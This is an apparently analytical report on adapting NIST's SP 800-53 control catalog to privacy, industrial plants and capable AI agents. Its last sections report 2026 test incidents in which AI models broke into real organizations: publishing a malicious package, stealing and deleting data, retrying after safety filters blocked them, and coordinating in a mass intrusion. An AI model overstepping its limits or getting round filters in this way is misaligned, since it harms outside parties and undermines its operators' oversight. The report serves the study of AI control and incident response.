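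Suppose the utility with the smart meters adopts the catalog voluntarily, then documents and publishes its purposes as "billing, grid management and analysis of household demand." An assessor could find PT-3 fully satisfied while the utility studies when each family goes to bed. If the utility later wanted to sell the analysis to insurers, it would have to check whether the sale fitted the original purposes. But the discussion of PT-3 on Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's policy page, *PT-3 Personally Identifiable Information Processing Purposes*, lists ways to allow an incompatible new purpose where appropriate, including obtaining people's consent and revising the privacy policy.

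Under AC-3(14), an enhancement in NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5, organizations are to let people see their personal information, but each organization chooses the mechanism and decides which elements people may see. A person who is refused can't invoke the control against anyone.

Three laws show what a legislature can add. The Privacy Act governs US federal agencies. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers most organizations that handle the data of people in the European Union.

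| | Individual rights | Limits on purpose | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | The organization chooses what people may see | The organization writes its own purposes | None of its own |
| Privacy Act | Citizens and permanent residents may see their records and ask for corrections | Agencies need consent to disclose records, with listed exceptions | People may sue the agency in federal court |
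| HIPAA Privacy Rule | Patients may get copies of their records and request corrections | Uses that the rule does not permit need the patient's written authorization | The federal health department can impose penalties |
| GDPR | People may see, correct and sometimes erase their data, and object to some uses | Organizations generally may not reuse data for incompatible purposes | Independent regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and courts can award compensation |

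The GDPR comes closest to treating authorized processing as a harm in itself. In 2019, for example, France's regulator fined Google €50 million for how it informed users and obtained their consent for personalized advertising, even though no data had been stolen.

The firmest rules in the PT family also come from statute. PT-7(2) prohibits organizations from processing information about how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with narrow exceptions, and PT-7(1) forbids them to deny someone a legal benefit for withholding a Social Security number. PT-8 requires agencies that match records between databases to give people notice and a chance to contest the findings before acting against them. All three restate duties federal agencies already had under the Privacy Act and its amendments. Where Congress had set no such rule, NIST mostly left organizations to define their own.

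Statutes can leave gaps too. The Privacy Act lets agencies disclose records without consent for "routine uses" that they define and publish themselves, and it lets some agencies exempt whole sets of records. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. Putting a rule into law therefore guarantees little by itself, but a law can give some of the decision about data use to a person or body outside the organization, which SP 800-53 cannot do.

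### Whether practice changed

There is little public evidence, and most of it comes from NIST. Its 2016 list of faults is the most damaging, because NIST publishes the catalog and agencies had by then worked with Appendix J for three years. Brooks and colleagues complained more generally that privacy assessors check whether a notice exists, not whether people are likely to read it and benefit from it. They blamed laws and policies that prescribed exact duties, such as giving notice, so the catalog can't be blamed for all the paperwork. Revision 5 improved the standard a little. Its control on privacy notices, PT-5, requires notices to be in plain language and to reach people at their first contact with the organization. But an organization can meet it without finding out whether anybody understood the notice.

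Defenders of the new risk model can point to its pilot projects. In a blog post about the 2017 report, NIST said that the results had exceeded its expectations and that the participating organizations had identified new privacy risks, ranked them, explained them to senior managers and put controls in place, usually a mix of policies and technical measures. This is some evidence that a better concept of harm helps people notice more privacy risks. However, NIST had funded the pilots and was praising its own method, and the post doesn't establish that anyone outside the organizations was better off.

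Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed the 2017 report in *New report helps U.S. federal agencies protect privacy* and thought companies should follow its advice as well as agencies. The Retail Industry Leaders Association (RILA) and other trade groups had expressed "strong concerns" about the draft's direction in *Comments on Privacy Risk Management for Federal Information*, even though the draft was addressed to federal agencies and bound no company.

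The best argument for the controls is probably just that they assign someone the job of carrying out a legal duty, such as publishing a notice or correcting a record, and give an assessor something to check. The duty does little if nobody in the agency has that job. Carrying out such duties involves documents, so a large amount of paperwork doesn't prove that the effort was wasted. Nor does it prove that people's data is better protected, which neither NIST's critique nor its pilots measured.

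### Revising a catalog for a new kind of harm

NIST published privacy controls in 2013, a model of privacy risk in 2017 and a catalog that combined the two in 2020. For the first few years, agencies had controls but no agreed account of the harm they should prevent, and compliance was the easiest thing to measure. This order seems to have mattered, and anyone who revises a catalog to cover another harm from permitted use, as some propose for AI models, would do better to define the harm first.

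Revision is also slow, as nine years passed between the first draft of Appendix J and the merged catalog. Even the overlays, which are in principle quicker, took longer to write than Appendix J took to go from draft to publication.

Still, the revision let NIST do two things that would have been harder with an overlay. NIST put a harm that involves no intruder into the main catalog, and it separated the privacy defaults from impact levels designed for another purpose. An AI revision could do both. But NIST took most of its firm privacy limits from the Privacy Act, and an AI revision would have no similar source unless a legislature had first decided what AI developers may not do.

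## Industrial control systems: security controls beside safety rules

In a factory, a pipeline or a power grid, a false command to a machine can kill people. NIST has been adapting its security control catalog, SP 800-53, to these settings since at least 2009 and has produced a mature overlay. But that overlay has always been used alongside safety standards that NIST doesn't write and, in some industries, binding rules, which weakens its appeal as a precedent for AI.

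### How a plant differs from an office

Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or change something in the physical world. Industrial control systems are the main kind. In a typical plant, small computers called controllers read sensors, open valves and start motors, while operators watch the results on screens.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, SP 800-82, third revision, 2023) explains how priorities differ between offices and industrial plants. An office mainly protects its data and can usually tolerate a few minutes of downtime. In a plant, human safety comes first and the process second, and even a brief outage may be unacceptable. Operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, so they can't reboot a machine whenever a patch arrives. Plant equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, compared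 with three to five for office equipment. Some of it has too little memory for encryption or error logs, and a vendor may withdraw its support if the owner installs outside security software.

Ordinary security work can therefore cause accidents, and Stouffer and colleagues list several:

- Someone ran a ping sweep, a basic scan that asks each device on a network to respond, and a nine-foot robotic arm on standby swung through 180 degrees.
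- A similar scan in a chip factory froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers.
- Consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into its control system and locked it up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.
- At NASA, a security patch and the reboot that followed stopped a large engineering oven from working properly. The resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware, and because the reboot had also impeded the alarm, nobody noticed for 3.5 hours.

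The scanning and testing accidents come from a 2005 report by Sandia National Laboratories, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens today. They do show that RA-5, the catalog's control on vulnerability scanning, can be dangerous when organizations apply it as they would in an office. The overlay keeps RA-5 in every baseline. The guide advises owners to schedule active scans for planned outages where possible. It also describes passive scanning, which only listens to existing traffic. This is safer, but it can take days and misses devices that send nothing during the scan.

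The catalog defines harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which still fits plants fairly well. Stouffer and colleagues repeat an example from FIPS 199 of a power plant that distributes electricity to a military base. Its managers see no harm in a stranger reading the sensor data, but they rate the potential impact of a loss of integrity or availability as high. An attacker who wants to damage a plant generally has to corrupt or block a command or a reading, and the catalog already covers these as losses of integrity and availability.

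### The overlay before and after

The overlay grew out of an appendix to the catalog. NIST (2015) moved the material into the second revision of SP 800-82, with tailored baselines for low, moderate and high-impact systems. The third revision updated the overlay to match the 2020 version of the catalog and extended it from industrial control systems to all operational technology (OT), including building controls and door-access systems. That update took three years. By October 2023, NIST had itself developed only three official overlays, according to *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023), a US government explainer.

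Some of the changes alter which controls a system needs by default:

| Control | NIST's general baselines | The 2023 OT overlay | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures | None | Low, moderate and high | Staff should decide in advance how to respond to each kind of failure |
| SC-24, Fail in Known State | High | Moderate and high | A valve that fails in the closed position may cut off cooling |
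| SC-10, Network Disconnect | Moderate and high | None | The overlay instead requires, at every level, a way to cut off remote access |

Elsewhere the overlay keeps the control and adds advice. AC-7 limits failed login attempts, and an office usually meets it by temporarily locking the account. In a control room, a lockout could leave an operator unable to respond to an emergency. The overlay suggests recording the failed attempts and setting off an alarm for security staff, and it reserves enforced limits for accounts and machines that don't have to run continuously.

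SI-2 requires organizations to fix flaws and install security updates within a period they choose. The overlay acknowledges that many plants run software its makers no longer maintain, and that an owner sometimes must accept the added risk. It suggests measures such as limiting what can reach the vulnerable machine.

SI-17 shows the limits of an overlay. Its control statement is mostly a blank where the organization lists possible failures and the procedure for each. NIST added SI-17 to every baseline, so a plant that uses the overlay must have such a list. An assessor can check that the list exists and that the procedures work, but process engineers have to judge whether the list includes the failure most likely to blow up the plant.

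### Compensating controls

When a plant can't safely use a control, it may substitute a compensating one, as in ordinary tailoring. NIST doesn't consider this substitution a waiver. The owner has to document why the original was impossible, how the substitute protects the system equally well, and who accepts any remaining risk.

Suppose a turbine controller runs an operating system that its maker stopped supporting years ago. The owner can't patch it, and so can't meet SI-2 as written. Instead, the owner puts the controller behind a firewall that admits only the few commands the turbine needs, locks the cabinet, and monitors the traffic for anything unusual. The owner then records these substitutes in the security plan, along with the remaining risk, mainly that an attacker could misuse one of the permitted commands.

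This flexibility makes the overlay usable, but it also lets a poorly secured plant look compliant. The plant's owner judges whether an alternative control is equivalent, and also pays for it. The overlay even allows an organization to remove a control that contains a blank, on the reasoning that this amounts to filling the blank with "none".

### The safety engineers' own standards

Process engineers had their own methods for preventing plant explosions long before they worried about hackers. Those methods now rest largely on two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as chemicals and refining. Together they form the core of functional safety, the discipline of making sure that protective equipment works when needed.

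IEC 61511 mainly covers safety instrumented systems. In such a system, sensors monitor for a dangerous condition, a logic unit determines whether it has crossed a limit, and valves or switches bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers traditionally kept this system entirely separate from the ordinary control system so that a fault in one would not disable the other.

Engineers start from a hazard and calculate how reliable the protection has to be. Suppose that, without protection, the pressure in a chemical tank would reach a dangerous level once every five years, and the company will tolerate this only once in 10,000 years. The protection has to cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. If a mechanical relief valve fails one time in ten, it provides a factor of 10. The safety system has to provide the remaining factor of 200, so it may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. This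 puts it in safety integrity level 2, which covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000. There are four levels, and higher levels require more rigorous design and testing.

SP 800-53 lists safeguards but sets no target for how often a disaster may happen. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but nobody has a stable rate for how often a determined attacker will cause a failure, so security specialists would struggle to set such a target.

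Functional safety also has separate people in charge. A process safety engineer signs off on the hazard analysis and usually has no role in running the computer network. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to analyze their hazards, and it has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as good engineering practice. Stouffer and colleagues defer to this discipline: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

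### Triton

In 2017, a security breach at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the plant's safety system. The attackers moved from the company's network to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, where they installed malicious software that investigators later named Triton. In August, some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down part of the plant, as designed. Nobody was hurt. The shutdown probably resulted from a mistake by the attackers, and it prompted the investigation that uncovered the software. The US government has blamed a Russian state research institute.

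The attackers' final aim is uncertain, but many analysts concluded that they wanted to be able to disable the safety system before causing an accident. In the example of the tank, the engineers can multiply the factors of 10 and 200 only if the valve and the safety system fail independently, and their starting figure of once in five years is valid only if nobody raises the pressure on purpose. An intruder who can operate the controls and switch off the safety system invalidates both assumptions, however high the integrity level.

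Safety engineers need security controls. The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, required a security risk assessment of the safety system. Stouffer and colleagues warn that some modern designs combine control and safety functions, which could give a sophisticated attacker access to both.

The overlay would have helped at the Saudi plant, though not completely. Its controls on separating networks and restricting remote access address the attackers' route. Investigators also reported that staff had left the controllers' physical keys in the position that permits reprogramming. The overlay mentions such key switches under SC-51, Hardware-Based Protection, but does not include that control in any baseline, so operators could follow the overlay's defaults and never consider it. At the moderate and high levels, the overlay does add training on suspicious behavior, and its examples include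 a controller in programming mode when it should be running.

Neither discipline could have replaced the other, because network specialists would not have known which state of the plant was safe, and the safety calculation did not include an intelligent attacker. Process engineers had designed the plant's last protection to fail safely, and it worked that day partly by luck.

### Binding rules for the grid and pipelines

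Private companies own most American power lines, pipelines and reactors, and they do not have to follow the catalog or the overlay. Regulators have therefore separately made some security measures mandatory.

Rules for the electric grid came first. After a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over mandatory reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts the standards with the industry, and FERC approves them or sends them back. In 2008, FERC approved the first cybersecurity standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP).

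NERC wrote its own requirements instead of adopting NIST's, and they leave utilities fewer details to decide. Under the CIP standard on patching, a utility must check for new security patches for its more important systems at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, it must install each relevant patch or commit to a dated plan for reducing the risk. NIST's SI-2 lets the organization choose the deadline. NERC can also impose penalties, and in 2019 it fined one energy company $10 million for violations between 2015 and 2018.

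Pipelines had only voluntary federal security guidelines until 2021. That May, criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries a large share of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack would spread, and drivers across the Southeast faced fuel shortages. Within weeks, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, issued a directive requiring the most critical operators to report incidents and name a security coordinator. A second directive in July ordered specific protective measures.

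Operators complained that the second directive was too rigid and that some of its measures suited office networks better than pipelines, which is the problem the overlay exists to solve. In July 2022, TSA rewrote the directive to specify required outcomes. An operator now has to separate its business and pipeline networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if the business network fails, and submit a plan for TSA's approval. The emergency procedure let the agency act in weeks, without the usual public comment, but TSA's first attempt lasted only a year. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule.

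### A law that borrows the catalog

Nuclear power is the closest example of a regime built on NIST's list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, issued a rule in 2009 (10 CFR 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*) that requires each plant to give "high assurance" that it can protect its safety, security and emergency systems from cyberattack. The plant must withstand attacks up to the "design basis threat", the NRC's official description of the adversary a plant must be able to defeat.

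The rule is short and doesn't mention NIST. The detail is in Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC published in January 2010 as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities*. A 2014 contractor report for the agency, *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cyber Security Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains how the NRC took most of the guide's controls from SP 800-53's high baseline. As they would for an overlay, experts decided whether each control could be used almost unchanged, was already covered by another NRC rule, needed modification, or didn't apply.

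The guide is advice, and a plant may propose another method that satisfies the rule. But each plant has to submit a security plan, which becomes part of its license once the NRC approves it. Advice that began in NIST's catalog then becomes a legal duty, and NRC inspectors check that the plant meets it.

The NRC also took some decisions away from the operator. The 2014 report describes the differences from NIST's ordinary process:

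- The plant must implement a control as written, adopt an alternative that protects at least as well, or show that the attack path doesn't exist.
- The plant may not discount a threat because it seems unlikely. The NRC defines the threat.
- Managers can't simply accept a cyber risk. A qualified senior manager may suspend a security measure in an emergency, when public health and safety immediately require it.
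- Safety still takes precedence. If a control would harm a critical function, the plant has to find an equally strong alternative.

Separate regimes can also leave gaps or overlap. FERC's 2008 order on the grid exempted facilities that the NRC regulated, but the NRC was concerned with sabotage that could release radiation. Neither agency covered equipment that mattered mainly for keeping electricity flowing. FERC closed the gap with a further order, which created a possible overlap, and the agencies needed a memorandum of agreement to settle that the NRC would cover the equipment.

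In 2014 the nuclear industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned to narrow the range of systems that plants must protect, and the NRC (2021) refused. The agency did accept an industry method that varies the protection according to the consequences of an attack. In June 2026 it went further and proposed, in *Modernizing Security Requirements*, to replace prescriptive security rules, including some on cybersecurity, with more flexible ones based on performance and risk. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, listed January 11, 2027, as the scheduled date for the final rule. Much of the nuclear model may therefore change soon.

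| | Who must comply | Source of the safeguards | Who settles the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's OT overlay | Nobody outside government, unless a contract or rule requires it | NIST's catalog | The operator |
| NERC CIP | Companies that run the high-voltage grid | NERC's own standards | The standards, with some room for utilities' own plans |
| TSA directives | Pipeline operators that TSA considers critical | Outcomes that TSA sets | The operator, in a plan that TSA approves |
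| 10 CFR 73.54 | Commercial reactors | Mostly NIST's high baseline | The NRC |

### Why an overlay was enough for its part

Most of the evidence for the OT overlay shows that it has been accepted. NIST has maintained it through several revisions, the NRC drew on the same body of work, and Stouffer and colleagues suggest that it could serve as a model for other overlays. No one has shown that plants using it suffer fewer attacks or accidents, and this would be hard to find out because private owners may follow it without telling anyone.

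Its acceptance seems to have depended on conditions that people who cite it don't always mention. An attack on a plant works through corrupted or blocked commands, which the catalog was already meant to prevent. Engineers also understand the physics well enough to list the main hazards and identify the plant's safe state. Many plants have mechanical devices, such as relief valves, that no software can override.

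The most important condition is probably that someone else was responsible for process safety. NIST could leave explosions out of its overlay because safety engineers had their own standards and analysis, and the authority to reject a security measure. Where safety engineering is missing or weak, a plant could satisfy every control in the overlay and still be likely to explode.

The nuclear rule also depends on this division between security and safety. It made a version of NIST's list binding, let the NRC define the threat and stopped managers from accepting the risk on the public's behalf. But it deals only with cyberattacks, while separate NRC rules cover whether the reactor itself is safe. A legislature could use the same method to make AI developers protect their models from theft. It would still need experts and a regulator to make sure the model itself behaves safely, as reactor engineers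 and the NRC do for reactors.

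## What is distinctive about capable AI systems

NIST could leave explosions out of its industrial overlay because safety engineers already dealt with them. AI has no equally settled profession to handle what an overlay omits, so it matters which problems capable AI systems add to those that catalogs already handle. Seven properties are the main candidates for what sets these systems apart, and the table gives a rough judgment of which earlier technologies share them.

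| Property | Ordinary software | Cloud services | Personal data | Industrial plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train the behavior instead of specifying it | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Only testing reveals what the system can do | Partly, for hidden flaws | Partly | Partly, since combined records can reveal new facts | Rarely |
| Authorized users can do harm with it | Partly | Partly, when criminals rent servers | Yes | Partly, as with permitted pollution |
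| It can work around its operator's limits | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Nobody can recall a stolen copy | Yes | Yes, for data stored there | Yes | No |
| It can do harm before release | Rarely | Rarely | Partly, during collection | Yes, during tests and start-up |
| The harm falls on outsiders | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Four of the seven have a clear precedent somewhere, and the others have partial ones. Spam filters have learned from examples for decades, for instance, and employees sometimes work around their employer's rules. But a precedent doesn't mean that a catalog coped well. NIST needed nine years to fit harm from authorized use of personal data into SP 800-53, and organizations still set most of the limits for themselves. The earlier cases suggest three questions to ask about each property:

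- Can a control express the safeguard?
- Can an assessor detect failure? FedRAMP's reviewers had the right controls for Microsoft's GCC High and still couldn't tell whether its data traveled encrypted.
- Can the organization that operates the system properly decide how much of the risk to accept? For cyberattacks on reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's answer is no.

### The test intrusions of 2026

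Much of the recent evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when AI companies discovered that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described three break-ins by its models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Google and Meta reported similar cases. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many company researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes, though nobody has established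 the number.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. They also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

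- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a record. It attacked the same company in four separate runs.
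- An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet and broke into outside accounts. It stopped when it recognized its mistake.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and it went on to enter an outsider's machine.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden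 their actions, coordinated with one another or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

### Trained behavior and unlisted abilities

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it misbehaves they can usually find and fix the faulty line. An AI developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training tasks. Nobody writes down how the model will act in a new situation, and nobody can reliably predict this from the weights.

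Anthropic had this problem when it looked for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found mild versions in roughly 2 to 4 percent of the training episodes it checked, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and the company could not identify a root cause. The biased reasoning had also become rarer in newer models, mostly before anyone was tracking it closely. The company credits changes it made to training for other reasons, so part of the improvement was accidental.

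SI-2, the catalog's control on fixing flaws, is written for flaws that somebody can identify and repair. An overlay could still require developers to test for named kinds of bad behavior and limit how often they may occur. Anthropic has since added this kind of test to its pre-release checks, so a control can describe the safeguard. An assessor would have more trouble judging whether the tests are adequate, because a test covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Anthropic's earlier checks had given no warning, and they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. An assessor who asked whether Anthropic tested its models before release would have found that it did, but that answer would not have revealed the gap.

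Changes in training can also matter more than anything visible in the surrounding software. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38 percent of runs. An assessor could not tell which version was running by inspecting servers and access rules.

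The vendor of an accounting program can list its features, but the developer of an AI model learns what it can do largely by trying things. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the generality of these systems makes it hard to identify all their abilities and uses. Ordinary software has a partial equivalent in undiscovered vulnerabilities, which is why the catalog requires scanning. But a scanner looks for known kinds of flaw, and the owner wants to remove whatever it finds, whereas customers often pay for a model's skill at finding weaknesses in code.

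A control can therefore require ability tests, but those tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because a model that fails may succeed with more time, better tools or a clearer prompt. Longer tests can also reveal behavior that shorter ones miss. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it came across the real company, so a shorter exercise would have shown nothing wrong.

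For many uses, an organization can sensibly decide how much unpredictability to tolerate, much as it does with a new employee. If a chatbot summarizes meetings badly, the organization that chose it bears most of the consequences. The case for leaving this decision to the organization weakens as the model's abilities increasingly affect people who had no part in choosing it.

### Harm done with the model

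In 2023, Ee and colleagues made a still useful distinction between attacks on a model, such as tampering with its training ("effect on model"), and the use of a model against others ("effect on world"). MITRE already kept a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking models, called ATLAS. Ee and colleagues wanted MITRE or an industry body to expand it and build a companion covering malicious use, with limited public access so that attackers could not learn from it. They also pointed out that AI had no equivalent of SP 800-53, and recommended a detailed catalog of controls for frontier safety and security.

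NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

Attackers are already misusing AI. Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which groups abused Claude, and tried to estimate how much more harm Claude enabled them to do. It argued that attackers gain more from working faster at every stage, against more targets and with fewer resources, than from AI developing new ways to break into systems, and that people worry too narrowly about that risk.

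The smart meter in the privacy case shares this property, since its readings can cause a problematic data action without any intruder. Ordinary tools can also be dual-use, but a capable model performs part of the work, so the user may need less skill.

The catalog's access controls determine who may use a model but barely address which answers an authorized user should get. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and responses and can end a session. It ran three of them on the first three test intrusions, and each flagged more than 40 percent of the model's turns in every intrusion. An overlay could fill some of this gap with a new control requiring such screening, which an assessor could test with sample requests.

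The assessor would still need an agreed list of what the classifier should block. A company checking its own defenses and a criminal preparing an attack may type the same question, and a strict filter hinders both. Anthropic leaves its classifiers out of security tests partly because they would flag so much. The developer is also poorly placed to decide alone how strict the filter should be, because it earns money from the user while someone else suffers the attack.

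### Agents that exceed their limits

Both of Ee and colleagues' categories involve a malicious person, and they acknowledged that this approach deals only with adversaries. The 2026 intrusions involved no adversary. Nobody had tampered with Claude or asked it to attack a real company. It was acting as an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named this kind of event an "AI control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. An AI control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set to define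 the task or preserve human oversight. The incident need not affect anyone outside the organization. The agencies call an action that comes close to becoming an incident a near-miss.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If someone hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the result as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. This separates the new category from attacks on the model, although investigators may not know at first which they are dealing with. The NSA's press release (2026) uses a looser description: significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its monitor inside a laboratory would fit the joint definition but might not fit the NSA's.

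The agencies contrast their definition of a control incident with NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's server. The agencies also consider some events outside the cyber domain to be possible control incidents, such as an agent moving a machine's physical parts without permission, contacting people it shouldn't, or making unauthorized payments.

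The separation is less clear than the agencies suggest. The definition of cybersecurity incidents they quote also covers violations of an organization's acceptable use policies, and an unauthorized payment would probably violate one. Supporters of overlays could therefore reasonably argue that the existing definition is broad enough. The change of direction still affects how people respond. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) observes that security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and a victim who operates the system, and that patching the system usually makes it less vulnerable. After a control incident, patching the victim's server does not change the agent's behavior. The agent's operator has to change something, even though it may have suffered no damage.

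Ordinary software exceeds its limits when it is faulty, but it rarely looks for another route when blocked. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a safety filter stopped it, though with only simple changes. Agents have also cooperated in ways their operators did not plan. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) counts seven incidents involving several agents, and in each one the agents communicated through a channel that their environment was not meant to provide. In the largest, which involved Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents used the channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion. An independent investigation concluded that they "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". OpenAI attributed the incident to impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods and messages between models.

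The nearest precedent for an AI agent that breaks the rules is an employee who does. Under SP 800-53, an organization gives people rules of behavior and obtains their acknowledgment (PL-4), and it sanctions those who break the rules (PS-8). An overlay could extend PL-4 to agents by requiring the operator to state the rules in the agents' instructions. Sanctions give people a reason to comply, and they have no obvious equivalent for agents.

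Organizations may also lack authority over some of the agents involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes controls that one organization carries out alone because it governs the whole system. It warns that the organization no longer governs the whole system when, for example, a customer brings their own agent. The operator then has to accept or refuse a risk that depends partly on someone else's software.

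### What the October practices take from cybersecurity

The three agencies published ten voluntary practices, arranged by stage: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies attached codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and sometimes cited SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response. The table covers the first thirteen recommendations, which concern technical controls and readiness.

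| Recommendation | Reference to existing guidance |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Give agents only the access their task needs | PR.AA-05, limiting access |
| 1.2 Use single-use infrastructure and keep agents to intended channels | PR.IR-01, protecting networks from unauthorized use |
| 1.3 Tell agents the scope and limits of the task | None |
| 1.4 Restrict ways to persist, communicate without permission or copy weights | ID.RA-05, understanding risk; PR.IR-01 |
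| 1.5 Limit network access, if possible to an approved list | PR.IR-01 |
| 1.6 Adopt a policy with automatic responses to defined scenarios | SP 800-61 only |
| 1.7 Build ways to stop agents quickly | RS.MI-01, containing incidents |
| 1.8 Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often | ID.RA-05; ID.RA-06, choosing responses to risk |
| 1.9 Test the controls with people and AI systems | ID.IM-02, learning from tests |
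| 1.10 Follow good engineering practice | PR.DS-01, protecting stored data; PR.PS-06, secure development |
| 2.1 Define warning signs and severity scores | ID.RA-06; RS.MA-03, ranking incidents |
| 2.2 Run drills | ID.IM-02 |
| 2.3 Give outsiders a way to report incidents | SP 800-61 only |

Ten of the thirteen recommendations carry a CSF reference, which supports the view that much of the work is familiar. But a reference is little evidence of how well the older outcome fits. Recommendation 1.8 is that developers design their security on the assumption that the agents inside it will attack it. The two outcomes it cites are about assessing and responding to risk in general, and an organization could meet both without making that assumption.

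A missing reference doesn't prove that a recommendation is new. Recommendation 2.3 lacks one, but it resembles the public channel for reporting vulnerabilities that every NIST security baseline already requires through RA-5(11). The CSF also has an outcome for handling such reports, which the agencies could easily have cited. The missing reference at 1.3 seems more meaningful, since the CSF has no outcome about telling software which limits to respect.

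The CSF codes also refer to outcomes, not controls, so an assessor would still need someone to write the control statements, fill in the blanks and decide what evidence to collect. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents, finds the categories in NIST's frameworks useful but says that tests of capable agents need more detail on task scope, permission to use tools, channels between agents and infrastructure changes that a model triggers. The October practices address the first three in about a sentence each.

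The practices leave the decision about risk with the developer. According to CyberScoop, they call for senior executives to learn the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and for companies to work with independent outside auditors. They also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on such monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. Outside auditors could tell executives more about the risk, but under voluntary guidance they can't stop a restart.

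### Which failures the existing controls name

The misconfigured network is an ordinary security failure. SC-7(5) requires organizations to block network traffic by default and allow only approved exceptions. SA-9 requires them to hold outside providers to security requirements, and the same evaluation partner had built all four of Anthropic's exercises. An assessor could have found the open connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and supporters of overlays can fairly treat this as their best evidence.

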